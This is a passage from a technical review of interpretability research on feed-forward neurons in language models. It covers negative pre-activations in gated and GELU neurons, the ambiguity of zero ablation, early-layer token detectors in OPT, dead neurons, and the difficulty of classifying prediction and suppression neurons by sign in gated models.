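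On TSE, Llama and Mistral fell almost to chance, while the control slightly improved their scores. On the other tasks, the control did more harm than the other intervention. The final abstract of *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* calls this a double dissociation between syntax and other capabilities. This fits Llama and Mistral but not Qwen, where the two interventions did about equal harm to the other tasks and differed by less than four points on TSE.

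Further tests in Llama support a link to grammar. Compared with the control, the intervention made determiners, punctuation and auxiliary verbs harder to predict, but not nouns, adjectives or main verbs. Early layers were the most sensitive. Changing only the first four layers raised the error by 20% on words such as "any" and "ever", which usually need a negative context. Errors grew as Kong and colleagues extended the intervention to more layers.

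One neuron in Pythia-1.4B shows how negative pre-activations can separate words. Of the ten token pairs it separated most strongly relative to their similarity, such as "for" and "the", eight had two negative pre-activations, one more negative than the other. GELU turns the more negative one into almost zero and leaves the other visibly negative. Such pairs were less common in Llama, where most of the strongly separated pairs had one positive and one negative value. The intervention, which sets negative values to zero, did more damage in layers with more doubly negative pairs. Kong and colleagues treat this correlation with caution, because the intervention completely erases the difference within such a pair and could itself produce the pattern.

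They also compared several changes to the activation function in Wasserstein neurons. Replacing the positive part of Swish with a straight line made little difference. Setting positive values to zero did more damage than setting negative ones to zero, as one would expect if most of the information is on the positive side. Reversing the sign of the negative values did the most damage, raising perplexity from 6.50 to 2277 when 2% of neurons were altered.

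Kong and colleagues conclude that the sign itself carries essential information. Their comparison between reversing negative values and setting them to zero is not quite even, because changing −0.2 to +0.2 moves the value twice as far as changing it to 0. The comparison with positive values is stronger evidence, because those values are typically much larger, yet deleting them did less damage than reversing the sign of the small negative ones.

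The contrast with ReLU is less well supported. In one layer of OPT-1.3B, the Wasserstein neurons departed from a normal distribution on the positive side, whereas in the same layer of Pythia-1.4B they departed from it on the negative side. The first version of the paper presented structure on the negative side as specific to models with smooth activation functions, and the revised version makes this claim more weakly. Such a difference is plausible because a ReLU neuron's negative pre-activations cannot affect the output, but the two models also differ in other ways, including their training data.

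The negative side may be important only to models that had it during training. *Closed Gates Leak* reports that setting the gate factor of every closed gate to zero broke ten trained models, leaving them with losses of 3.9 to 13.3 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss), whereas Qwen2.5-0.5B normally has a loss of about 2.7 on the same texts. Phasing out the negative side during further training was much less harmful. Qwen2.5-0.5B ended up 0.165 nats worse than before, and the gap to a model given ordinary further training was still narrowing. Models with 51 million parameters reached practically the same loss without a negative side (3.439) as with one (3.441), though two random seeds are too few to detect a difference below about 0.01.

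### Zero as an "off" value

Researchers often test what a neuron does by fixing its activation at zero. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025), a study of gated models, seems to suggest that zero doesn't switch neurons off. The study looked for neurons that respond mainly to text in one language, in Llama-3.1-8B and other models. In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama questions in one language and tried to make it answer in another. With their largest selection of neurons, raising the activations of the target language's neurons worked in 43.3% of cases. Setting the original language's neurons to zero as well increased the success rate to 55.4%.

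In a second experiment, they disabled the neurons for English and other common languages, one language at a time, to see which language the model would use instead. Setting the activations to zero did not have "the required effects", so they used −1 in Llama and −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo, where no value between 0 and −2 had been enough.

To interpret this, we need to know which quantity they changed. They refer to the values after the gated projection, which could mean the gate factor or the full activation. Setting either one to zero gives the same result, but setting them to any other value does not. The table shows the resulting activation for a neuron with a gate reading of 2, an input reading of 3 and a normal activation of 5.3.

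| Quantity that the researcher fixes | Activation if fixed at 0 | Activation if fixed at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate reading | 0 | −0.81 |
| Gate factor | 0 | −3 |
| Input reading | 0 | −1.76 |
| Activation | 0 | −1 |

A gated neuron writes nothing when either its gate factor or its full activation is fixed at zero, so the neurons in the second experiment were off. Negative values changed what the neurons wrote instead of turning them off. If Gurgurov and colleagues fixed the gate factor at −1, they used a value far below Swish's minimum of −0.278, and each selected neuron wrote −(w_in · x) · w_out on every token, including those where its gate would have been closed. If they fixed the full activation at −1, each neuron subtracted w_out on every token. Because of the sign symmetry, a neuron may normally support a language with negative activations, in which case subtracting w_out could strengthen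 that language.

Setting neurons to zero more likely fell short because too few were selected. For English in Llama, Gurgurov and colleagues' method selects between 61 and 151 of more than 450,000 neurons, depending on the cutoff, compared with between 1,492 and 5,687 for Tibetan. The model probably processes English with many neurons that also respond to other languages, and these were still working.

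Even when zero switches a neuron off, it may not be the neuron's usual value. It is for a ReLU neuron that is rarely active. But a GELU neuron whose pre-activation stays near −0.75 on most text usually subtracts about 0.17 times w_out, and later layers may have adapted to that. Setting its activation to zero removes this steady contribution along with any response to particular tokens. To avoid this, some researchers substitute the neuron's average activation. In a gated neuron that uses both signs, though, the average can be close to zero even when individual activations are large.

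Studies of gated neurons should therefore specify what they change. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* defines every intervention on a neuron as a change to the full activation, the number that multiplies w_out.

### Which criteria carry over

| Criterion for "active" | ReLU | Ungated GELU or Swish | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differs from zero | Exactly the tokens on which the neuron writes | Nearly every token | Nearly every token |
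| Activation is positive | Same tokens | Tokens with a positive pre-activation; the neuron also writes weakly on others | Depends on an arbitrary sign |
| Pre-activation (gate reading) is positive | Same tokens | Same as the row above | Well defined, but mixes adding and subtracting w_out |
| Activation is large in size | The strongest responses | The strongest responses | The strongest responses, in both directions |

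The last criterion is the best choice for comparing all three designs. Keeping large values also preserves a model's behaviour better than keeping positive gate readings. *Closed Gates Leak* applies a method called CATS, which sets gate factors to zero if they are small in size, to the same ten models that broke without their closed gates. Removing half of all gate factors in this way raised the loss by only 0.06 to 0.35 nats. Most of the removed values, 59 to 85%, came from closed gates. Many closed gates are therefore dispensable, but a zero threshold on the gate reading also discards the ones that matter. (The comparison is not fully controlled, since removing every closed gate eliminates more than half of the values.)

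A fixed activation cutoff does not carry over between layers or models, because typical activation sizes differ. An activation of 2 may be exceptional in one layer and ordinary in another. Shabalin and Piotrowski instead count roughly the 50 largest activations in a layer as "on" for each token. In their tests, examples from the top of a neuron's activation range were about as easy to distinguish from other features' examples as a transcoder feature's examples were. Examples from the whole range were harder to distinguish. A high cutoff thus gives clearer descriptions, but they cover only part of what the neuron does.

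The weaker activations also matter collectively. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest activations in Gemma 3 4B, the layer's output approximated the original less well than a constant average would have. But after they trained a linear map to correct the output, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than with transcoders, so the strongest neurons evidently carry much of the information needed for those predictions.

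The sign of a gated neuron's activation matters as well as its size, because the sign determines the direction of the neuron's write. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on "again" and −5 on "river". Judged by size alone, it detects both tokens. If it lowers the score of "again" after reading "again", it raises the score of "again" after reading "river". A search for detectors that suppress their own tokens in a gated model therefore has to determine the direction of the write separately for each token.

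## Early-layer neurons that detect a token and suppress it

A neuron can respond to a token and, by responding, lower the score of that same token. This is one of the three operations that papers call suppression. Let a be the neuron's activation when the current token is t, and let u_t be the unembedding vector of t. The neuron suppresses its own trigger if

a · (w_out · u_t) < 0

The neuron lowers the score of t as the next token, so it makes an immediate repetition less likely. An active ReLU neuron always has a positive activation a, so the sign of w_out · u_t alone determines whether it raises or lowers that score. For a gated neuron, the sign of a also matters because a can be negative.

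In *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023; ACL 2024), Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis found that OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters have early-layer neurons that detect a token and suppress it. They used only whether each neuron's activation was zero at each token. They loaded one layer at a time, so they could process even the largest model on a single GPU.

### Dead neurons in the first half of OPT

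The study began with how often each neuron is active. The sample for this part had over 20 million tokens, including encyclopedia articles, code, court opinions, medical abstracts and parliamentary debates. Some neurons were at zero on every token, and Voita and colleagues call these dead. In some layers of the 66B model, more than 70% of neurons were dead. All the layers with many dead neurons were in the first half of the network. Larger models had more of them, and their remaining neurons were active less often. (The 350M model, which differs in its normalization, had none.)

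A neuron that is dead in this sense may still respond to something very rare. Suppose a neuron activates at random on one token in 10 million. It has about a 14% chance of staying at zero throughout a sample of 20 million tokens, yet it would have activated about 18,000 times over OPT's 180 billion training tokens.

Voita and colleagues accept that some dead neurons may be of this kind. They explain the pattern by proposing that early layers mostly deal with simple features such as single words. The number of such features is limited, so a large model can dedicate neurons to individual words and still have some left over. Later layers, in their account, represent far more concepts than they have neurons, so none are idle. This explanation fits the trend with model size, but they did not test it directly.

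### How the study identified token detectors

For the next part, Voita and colleagues used over 5 million tokens and concentrated on the first half of each model. They identified token detectors in three steps:

1. They kept the neurons for which between one and five tokens account for at least 95% of activations.
2. Of those tokens, they kept the ones on which the neuron is active at least 95% of the time.
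3. They counted the neuron as a detector if the remaining tokens still account for at least 95% of its activations.

They ignored the marker that begins each text, because it causes most of the activations of many neurons.

Suppose a neuron has 1,000 activations, of which 700 are on " weather" (with a space before it), 270 on "Weather" and 30 on other tokens. If " weather" occurs 710 times and "Weather" 280 times, the neuron is active on 99% and 96% of their occurrences, respectively. Both tokens pass the second step and together account for 97% of activations, so the neuron is a detector. If "Weather" occurs 400 times instead, the neuron misses about a third of its occurrences, and "Weather" fails the second step. The neuron is then not a detector, because " weather" alone accounts for only 70% of activations.

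The 66B model has 5,351 token detectors, or about 0.2% of its 2.4 million neurons. Most detect several forms of one word, such as the singular and plural, with and without a capital letter. The detectors in any one layer cover at most about 1,500 tokens, but all layers together cover more than 10,000, because each layer mostly detects tokens that the layers below do not. In the smaller models, the number of detectors rises with depth and then falls. Models with 13 billion parameters or more have many detectors from the first layer.

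Voita and colleagues also looked for neurons that detect three-token sequences, allowing up to 50 sequences per neuron and otherwise keeping the same criteria. Larger models again had more detectors, and the number of sequences covered jumped sharply at 30 billion parameters.

### What the detectors write

To find out what the detectors do, Voita and colleagues projected their output weights onto the vocabulary. Earlier researchers had mostly looked at the tokens with the highest scores in such a projection, but Voita and colleagues also looked at the lowest. For example, neuron 34,220 in layer 5 of the 66B model detects " weather", " Weather", "weather" and "Weather". The table lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores in its projection.

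| Highest scores | | Lowest scores | |
|---|---|---|---|
| " patterns" | 0.11 | "antry" | −0.08 |
| " conditions" | 0.10 | "bart" | −0.08 |
| " pattern" | 0.10 | "Weather" | −0.07 |
| " condition" | 0.08 | " Weather" | −0.07 |
| "proof" | 0.07 | " weather" | −0.07 |

The tokens on the left are natural continuations, as in "weather patterns" or "weatherproof". Three of the neuron's four triggers are on the right, along with two unrelated word fragments. The neuron promotes tokens that may follow "weather" and suppresses "weather" itself at the same time. For over 80% of the detectors, the output weights point away from the detected tokens, though those tokens aren't always at the very bottom of the list.

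Voita and colleagues take this as evidence that the model explicitly removes information about the current token, rather than just obscuring it by adding other information. Suppose the residual stream starts as a vector of length 1 in the direction of "weather", and later layers add a vector of length 3 at right angles to it. The cosine between the stream and the "weather" direction falls from 1 to 0.32, but their dot product is still 1 because the "weather" component hasn't changed. A neuron that detects "weather" and adds a vector in the opposite direction reduces the dot product too.

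The evidence that these neurons detect tokens is stronger than the evidence that they suppress them. Voita and colleagues used recorded activations to identify the tokens that trigger a neuron, but inferred its effect on those tokens from its output weights. They did not remove any detectors to see whether the triggers' scores rise, and a projection from layer 5 leaves out what nearly 60 later layers do with the neuron's contribution.

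The 80% figure also needs a baseline. Random output weights would point away from a given token about half the time, so 80% of 5,351 neurons is far more than chance. But if the output weights of early OPT neurons tend to point away from most of the vocabulary, the figure would be high even for tokens that don't trigger them. Comparing each detector's triggers with equally common tokens would test for this, but the study has no such comparison. A general tendency can't explain the "weather" neuron, though, because its triggers are among the tokens it suppresses most.

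### Positional and unigram neurons in GPT-2

Some neurons in OPT were active only at the first few positions of a text, whatever the text was about. This led Voita and colleagues to look for positional neurons in general. Using texts of 2,048 tokens, they calculated the mutual information between a token's position and whether the neuron is active:

I = (1/T) · Σ_p [ f_p · log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) · log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f)) ]

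Here T is the number of positions, f_p is how often the neuron is active at position p, and f is how often it is active overall. The result is zero if position makes no difference. With natural logarithms, a neuron scores 0.69 if it is always active in the first half of a text and never in the second, and 0.02 if it is active 60% of the time in the first half and 40% in the second. Voita and colleagues set the threshold at 0.05, which excludes some neurons that depend entirely on position, such as one that is active at only the first five positions and also scores about 0.02.

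In the second layer of the 125M model, ten positional neurons together cover every position in the text, and none is redundant. Each switches on and off repeatedly along the text. Oscillating neurons like these are the most common positional type in models below 6.7 billion parameters, but larger models have none.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the same measure to GPT-2 and found a similar variety of positional neurons, concentrated in layers 0 to 2, so this part of the OPT study carries over from ReLU to GELU. OPT and GPT-2 both add a vector for each absolute position to the token embedding, whereas Llama and most other gated models encode relative position inside attention. If Llama lacks positional neurons, this difference could be the reason. But a 125M model that Voita and colleagues trained without position encoding still developed positional neurons, though no oscillating ones. Gated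 models may therefore well have some, but there appears to be no published count.

GPT-2's closest counterparts to OPT's token detectors are the unigram neurons in its first two layers. Gurnee and colleagues did not select these neurons by the 95% criteria, so the numbers for the two models are not comparable. They found many near-duplicates. For example, two neurons may both detect "on" but respond differently depending on whether it is capitalized or has a space before it. They suggest that these neurons extend the token embedding by adding details that it has no room for.

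A neuron with that purpose would not need to suppress its token, and might strengthen it instead. Gurnee and colleagues do not report whether unigram neurons suppress or strengthen the tokens they detect. They use the term "suppression neurons" for late-layer neurons that make certain next tokens less likely. It would be easy to test whether neurons in GPT-2 or Pythia suppress the tokens that activate them, because a positive activation means the same for GELU as for ReLU, but no published study appears to have done so.

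### Clues from gated models

Gerstner and Schütze question whether the OPT finding holds for gated models, but they did not repeat the test. They base their doubt on which layers of gated models contain neurons that weaken the direction they read, and they note that OPT's detectors may not be neurons of that type.

An appendix to the same paper gives more direct, though informal, evidence. It describes about 40 neurons in OLMo-7B, most of which respond to a particular name, and the table shows four of them. The last column gives the direction of the write that the weights imply if both readings have the signs the projections suggest.

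| Layer and neuron | Responds to | What the weights resemble | Implied write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1758 | YouTube | All three vectors: famous websites, including YouTube | Towards the trigger |
| 4, 6517 | Ireland | All three vectors: Ireland, among other things | Towards the trigger |
| 4, 10882 | Italy | w_gate: Italy; w_in and w_out: the opposite of Italy | Towards the trigger |
| 29, 4101 | YouTube | w_gate and w_in: YouTube; w_out: nearly the opposite | Against the trigger |

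The Italy neuron shows why the signs matter. Its output weights point away from "Italy", so a ReLU neuron with those weights would suppress the token. But this neuron's input reading is negative when "Italy" is present, which makes its activation negative too. The neuron therefore subtracts w_out, which adds "Italy".

The late YouTube neuron behaves like OPT's detectors. It suppresses "YouTube" and promotes plausible continuations such as "views" and "channels". But OPT's detectors are in the first half of its layers, while this neuron is in layer 29 of a model whose layers are numbered 0 to 31. The early neurons in that model instead strengthen the token they respond to.

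The examples do not establish that trigger suppression has moved to the end of the network in gated models. Gerstner and Schütze picked them for "not very systematic reasons" and did not check whether they meet anything like the 95% criteria. They also interpreted the early neurons with the token embeddings and the late ones with the unembedding matrix, and this choice can change the apparent direction of a write.

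There is better evidence that gated models lose information about the current token in their early layers. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) examined the residual stream of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b at the last token of multi-token names and words. Llama-2-7b, for instance, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which has much to do with the word's meaning. At the last token of such groups, information about the current and previous tokens quickly disappears in the early layers.

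Detectors that suppress their triggers could cause this loss, but attention might also remove the information, the information might get buried, or neurons with closed gates might be responsible. *Closed Gates Leak* reports that the MLP layers of ten gated models write against the average direction in the residual stream by 15 to 46% of its size. In most of the ten, nearly all of this comes from neurons whose gates are closed. A search for token detectors would miss these neurons because they are not active on the token in the usual sense. OPT has no equivalent. But this weakening affects directions in general, so it does not explain why the loss is so pronounced at the end of multi-token words.

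### Dead neurons without exact zeros

Dead neurons are the only part of the OPT study that has been systematically counted in gated models. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) examines two open models trained with Muon, an optimizer (a rule for turning gradients into weight updates). It defines dead neurons using thresholds instead of exact zeros.

Dewulf and colleagues ran each model on text for 1,000 training steps, recording the gradients without changing the weights. They counted a neuron as dead if its share of the updates that Muon would make was less than 1% of the layer's average for both w_gate and w_in, and its root-mean-square activation was less than 5% of the layer's median. They chose these values because these thresholds had accurately identified dead neurons in models they had trained themselves.

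| Model | Part examined | Neurons | Dead | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rnj-1 (8.3 billion parameters, GEGLU) | all layers | 524,288 | about 5,630 | 1.1% |
| Laguna-XS.2 (33.4 billion, mixture of experts) | first layer | 8,192 | about 2,340 | 28.6% |

In Rnj-1, the dead neurons are mainly in the early layers, as in OPT. After layer ten, they make up less than 0.1% of the neurons in each layer. Laguna-XS.2 uses experts in every layer except the first, and Dewulf and colleagues found no dead neurons in the experts.

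These neurons are not necessarily dead by the OPT study's definition. A neuron with an activation of 10 on one token in a million and almost zero on all others has a root mean square of 0.01, which easily meets the activation condition in a layer with a median of 0.5. If its gradients are also small, it counts as dead, even though it may be a perfect detector of a rare word. The OPT study would have counted it as alive if that word had occurred even once in the sample. Such cases are probably a minority, because over 99% of the dead neurons in both models were dead on web text, mathematics and code alike.

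Dewulf and colleagues attribute the dead neurons in their SwiGLU models to the Muon optimizer. Under Muon, a neuron with unusually small gradients also gets unusually small updates, so it stays unimportant and its gradients stay small. When they modified Muon to give every neuron in a layer an equally large update, their models had no dead neurons. OPT is older than Muon, so its dead neurons must have another cause. That cause may be ReLU, because a ReLU neuron that outputs zero on every training token receives no gradient that could make it active again.

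The two families may therefore have dead neurons in the same layers for different reasons. Dewulf and colleagues describe their results on open models as preliminary and did not examine any trained with a different optimizer. We can't assume that the 28.6% in Laguna-XS.2 is typical of gated models, most of which predate the spread of Muon.

### Repeating the test on a SwiGLU model

No published study appears to have used the 95% criteria to find token detectors in a gated model and then checked whether they promote or suppress the tokens they detect. OLMo-7B would be a good place to start because its training data are public. The GLUScope data on that model are not enough, since they don't include per-token counts.

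The researcher would first need to choose how large an activation must be for a neuron to count as active, and the outcome could depend heavily on this cutoff. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on "weather", which makes up one token in 10,000, and 0.5 on 1% of all other tokens. With a cutoff of 1, the neuron is active only on "weather" and is a perfect detector. With a cutoff of 0.3, "weather" accounts for about 1% of its activations, so it doesn't qualify as a detector. The researcher should therefore apply the same procedure and the same kind of cutoff to OPT, because otherwise a difference between the models could reflect the different cutoff rules.

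The 95% criteria would then apply separately to positive and negative activations, so one neuron could count as two detectors. For each detected token, the researcher would multiply the average activation by w_out · u_t. For example, if the average activation on "weather" is −5.7 and w_out · u_t is 0.07, the neuron lowers the score of "weather" by about 0.4.

Two additions would make the result stronger than the original. Repeating the calculation for equally common tokens that do not trigger the neuron would provide the missing baseline. Setting the detectors to zero whenever their tokens occur would show whether those tokens' scores then rise.

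Model size also affects the comparison. Larger OPT models have more detectors, and the count of 5,351 comes from a model nearly ten times as large as OLMo-7B, so the right counterpart is OPT-6.7B.

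## Late-layer neurons that promote or suppress candidates for the next token

A neuron can also lower the score of a token that appears nowhere in the text so far. One neuron in GPT2-medium, for example, lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. This is the second operation that papers call suppression. Let a be the neuron's activation, u_c the unembedding vector of a token c, and S a small set of tokens. The neuron suppresses the candidates in S if

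a · (w_out · u_c)

is clearly negative for the tokens in S and close to zero for most others. If it is clearly positive for the tokens in S, the neuron promotes them.

The OPT detectors suppress the token that triggers them, so identifying them requires knowing both what a neuron reads and what it writes. Whether a neuron suppresses candidates for the next token depends only on what it writes and the sign of its activation a, so output weights are enough to identify suppression in ungated neurons but not in gated ones.

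### Reading a role from output weights

Gurnee and colleagues computed the cosine between each neuron's w_out and the unembedding vector of every token. In GPT-2 this gives about 50,000 numbers per neuron, and the shape of their distribution indicates the neuron's role. If z is the number for one token, m the mean over all tokens and s the standard deviation, three statistics describe the shape:

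variance = average of (z − m)²

skew = average of ((z − m) / s)³

kurtosis = average of ((z − m) / s)⁴

Variance measures how much the neuron's effects differ between tokens. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens lie far from the rest, and skew shows which side they are on. The table gives these statistics for five imaginary neurons with a vocabulary of 100 tokens.

| Role | Cosines with the 100 tokens | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
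|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.1 for two tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.0002 | 6.9 | 48 |
| Suppression | −0.1 for two tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.0002 | −6.9 | 48 |
| Partition | 0.03 for half, −0.03 for the other half | 0.0009 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed | 0.1 for one token, −0.1 for another, 0 for the rest | 0.0002 | 0 | 50 |
| None | a bell curve with standard deviation 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0 | 3 |

Prediction and suppression neurons thus have high kurtosis and differ in the sign of their skew. Partition neurons divide the vocabulary into two large groups, raising one and lowering the other, which gives them a high variance. (Some papers subtract 3 from the kurtosis so that a bell curve scores zero, and call the result excess kurtosis.)

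In GPT2-medium, one prediction neuron raises the scores of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. A partition neuron raises the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the scores of those that do not, so it helps determine whether the next token starts a new word. In the later layers, almost all of the universal neurons, those with close counterparts in models trained from other seeds, have one of these three roles.

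### Prediction neurons first, suppression neurons last

In all five GPT2-medium models, prediction neurons become increasingly common from about the middle of the network. At the very end, suppression neurons suddenly become much more common than prediction neurons.

This pattern in GPT-2 could have been an artifact of using the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them. A neuron that writes information about an input token can then look as if it were predicting that token. Pythia uses separate matrices. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found largely the same pattern.

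Geva and colleagues proposed that MLP layers build a prediction by promoting concepts in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues' result led them to limit this account to late layers and add suppression. In their view, the model first collects candidates, and the last layers then sharpen or correct the resulting probabilities.

### Suppression neurons that respond before the tokens they suppress

Gurnee and colleagues observed that suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. A neuron that suppresses years, for example, is active more often when the next token is a year, though one would expect it to be active where a year would be out of place.

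Their explanation is that these neurons respond when such a token is plausible but not certain. Suppose the rest of the model gives years a total probability of 50% in a certain kind of context, but a year follows only 30% of the time. A neuron that subtracts 0.85 from the logit of every year lowers this probability to 30%. The average loss for predicting whether a year comes next then falls from 0.69 to 0.61 nats, although the prediction gets worse in the 30% of cases where a year follows. If such contexts make up 2% of the text and years make up 1% of tokens, the neuron is active before 60% of all years but only 1.4% of other tokens.

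GPT-2 also has many prediction neurons and many suppression neurons for the same group of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these form an ensemble, in which each neuron makes partly independent errors and their sum is more accurate than any one of them. Both ideas fit the observations, but the researchers did not test either by removing suppression neurons and checking whether the model becomes overconfident. The correlational evidence would also fit a simpler account, in which suppression neurons respond to the same features as earlier prediction neurons and merely weaken an output that is usually too strong.

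### The stages-of-inference hypothesis

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, included the order of prediction and suppression neurons in a general account of what layers do at different depths. They deleted single layers, or swapped two adjacent ones, in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Without retraining, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token. Middle layers mattered least. Deleting or swapping the first layer, however, left every model's predictions close to random guesses.

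From this and other evidence they proposed four stages.

| Stage | Proposed function | Signs of it |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine the pieces of a word or name | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Work out meanings from context | A simple classifier can best tell which sense of "bank" a text uses, but the model's intermediate predictions are still vague |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn these features into candidates for the next token | Prediction neurons appear, and intermediate predictions become more definite |
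| Residual sharpening | Remove what the prediction no longer needs | Suppression neurons take over, and MLP layers write larger vectors |

The intermediate predictions come from the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream at a given depth by the unembedding matrix, as if the model ended there. Lad and colleagues stress that the boundaries between stages are approximate and that one layer can take part in several stages.

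To test the last stage, they ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating a block from the second half of the network lowered the entropy (uncertainty) of the final prediction, and repeating layers at 80 to 90% of the network's depth improved benchmark results. This supports the idea that late layers sharpen predictions, but it doesn't show that suppression neurons are responsible, since the repeated layers also contain attention heads and prediction neurons.

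Suppression neurons could sharpen a prediction by lowering the scores of weak candidates, or calibrate it by reducing the model's confidence in a strong favourite. The neurons that Gurnee and colleagues observed are active when the tokens they suppress are likely, which fits calibration better. Suppression neurons may do both, and counting them by layer cannot show which is more common.

The share of neurons that promote or suppress candidates for the next token varies widely, even among model families that use GELU. In the plots by Lad and colleagues, the more common of the two kinds reaches roughly 3% of a layer's neurons in GPT-2, 10% in Pythia and 25% in Phi.

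The June 2025 revision of their paper covers 16 models, five of which are gated (Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and Qwen 2.5 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B). Some of the signs in the table above that do not depend on neurons also hold in the gated models. In both Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, for example, the classifier for word senses works best in the middle layers, and uncertainty falls towards the end. Lad and colleagues also write that prediction neurons give way to suppression neurons across all 16 models. However, their main plots of neuron counts show only the 11 ungated models, and there is a basic problem with the claim about the other five.

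### Why skew cannot separate the two roles in a gated model

Lad and colleagues, like Gurnee and colleagues, use the sign of the skew to distinguish neurons that promote candidates from those that suppress them. In a gated neuron, negating both w_in and w_out flips that sign without changing the neuron's behaviour, so the same neuron can fall into either category.

Training does not favour one version over the other. The initial weights normally come from a distribution that is symmetric around zero, so a neuron is as likely to start with one pair of signs as with the reverse. Each training update then changes the two versions in mirror-image ways. A gated neuron's skew is therefore equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever the neuron ends up doing.

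Suppose the last layer of a gated model has 400 neurons with high kurtosis. Classifying them by skew alone would give about 200 prediction neurons and 200 suppression neurons, even if all 400 only promoted tokens. Each count would fall between 180 and 220 about 95% of the time. If Lad and colleagues applied their definition unchanged to Llama and Qwen, the curves for the two types should nearly coincide at every depth, and it would be surprising if suppression neurons clearly came to outnumber prediction neurons. The curves would not show any real change in the balance between the two roles.

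This problem does not affect the total number of high-kurtosis neurons, because reversing the signs does not change kurtosis. It also does not affect the number of partition neurons, because reversing the signs only swaps the two halves of the vocabulary. A study of a gated model can therefore use output weights to locate neurons that affect a few candidates, even if it cannot determine which of them promote and which suppress.

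The same limit applies to the plots in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026). Looped models run some of their layers several times for each token. Blayney and colleagues counted prediction and suppression neurons in several looped models and, for comparison, in ordinary ones. One of the looped models derives from the gated Llama 3.2 1B and runs four layers once, then six layers repeatedly, then four more once. Blayney and colleagues do not mention the sign problem when they discuss the counts.

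Looped models reportedly tend to have these neurons at similar depths to ordinary models. In all but one, the neurons are mostly in the closing layers that run only once. The exception is Ouro, which has no such layers and repeats all 24 of its layers. Ouro's neurons for particular tokens are therefore inside the loop, and the early layers of the next pass have to turn a nearly finished prediction back into something more general. The logit lens shows this in later passes, where its accuracy on multiple-choice questions first falls and then recovers. In the other looped models, the repeated layers contain few of these neurons however often they run, so the neurons seem to appear where the model is about to produce its output.

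### Estimating the sign in OLMo-7B

Gerstner and Schütze applied the three roles to the gated OLMo-7B-0424 and addressed the sign problem directly. They first selected neurons by kurtosis alone, having found that skew was usually large in size whenever kurtosis was high. Then they used the sign of

cos(w_in, w_gate) · skew

to separate prediction (positive) from suppression (negative). If the two reading vectors point in similar directions, a residual stream that opens the gate tends to give a positive input reading as well, so the activation is usually positive. If they point in opposite directions, it is usually negative. Reversing w_in and w_out changes the sign of both factors, so the product stays the same and the coin-toss problem disappears.

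The results for OLMo's 352,256 neurons are as follows.

| Role | Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1,319 | 0.37% |
| Suppression | 410 | 0.12% |
| Partition | 1,000 | 0.28% |

Most neurons in the first two groups are in the final layers, and partition neurons are too, though less consistently. This matches the findings in GPT-2 and Pythia. The earlier work also found that suppression neurons come after prediction neurons, but Gerstner and Schütze do not report whether this holds in their results.

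These counts are weak evidence of how common the roles are, because they depend on the chosen cutoffs. Gerstner and Schütze fixed the number of partition neurons at 1,000, which put the cutoff at a variance of 0.0007. For the other two roles, they set the cutoff at an excess kurtosis of 231, the level needed to exclude every partition neuron. In the simple case where a neuron affects some tokens equally and the rest not at all, it can affect at most about 0.4% of the vocabulary and still qualify. A neuron that promotes 1% of the vocabulary would have an excess kurtosis of only 95. Gurnee and colleagues used a kurtosis cutoff of 10 when they plotted the skews of late neurons in GPT-2, so the OLMo counts leave out many neurons that would have been included in that plot.

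The estimate of the sign is also weak, and Gerstner and Schütze call it "not very trustworthy". The two reading vectors are usually close to orthogonal, so an open gate is almost no evidence about the input reading of most neurons. Gerstner and Schütze's six detailed case studies allow a rough check, because they list each neuron's strongest activations on about 20 million tokens of text. The fourth column gives the role that follows from the formula, and the last shows what the neuron does to its token at its strongest activation.

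| Layer and neuron | Token | cos(w_in, w_gate) | Estimated role | Strongest activation | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28, 4737 | review | 0.53 | prediction | 13.75 | promotes |
| 28, 9766 | well | 0.48 | prediction | 18.63 | promotes |
| 29, 10900 | these | 0.50 | prediction | 12.79 | promotes |
| 30, 10972 | when | −0.45 | prediction | −6.14 | promotes |
| 31, 9634 | again | −0.72 | prediction | 5.12 | suppresses |
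| 29, 4180 | there | −0.03 | suppression | 14.41 | promotes |

The estimate is right for four neurons and wrong for two. The "there" neuron is the most informative case. Gerstner and Schütze chose it as the clearest suppression neuron in the model, but it activates most strongly after "here or", where it promotes "there". Its cosine of −0.03 is so close to zero that the sign of the estimate was practically arbitrary.

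Six hand-picked neurons are too few to give an error rate. The 410 neurons are 24% of the 1,729 with high kurtosis, so the count would be the same if all 1,729 mainly promoted tokens and the estimate were wrong for 24% of them. The count alone therefore does not establish that OLMo has a separate population of suppression neurons.

Individual gated neurons can suppress tokens. The "again" neuron suppresses "again" when it is strongly active, often on punctuation where the text continues with "meanwhile" or "instead". Some of its weaker activations of the opposite sign occur where "again" would fit, such as after "once", and there it promotes the word. The "when" neuron also does both. If "when" is not yet among the model's candidates, the neuron promotes it where other words about time are likely and suppresses it further where they are not. Calling either neuron a prediction neuron or a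 suppression neuron therefore describes only some of its activations.

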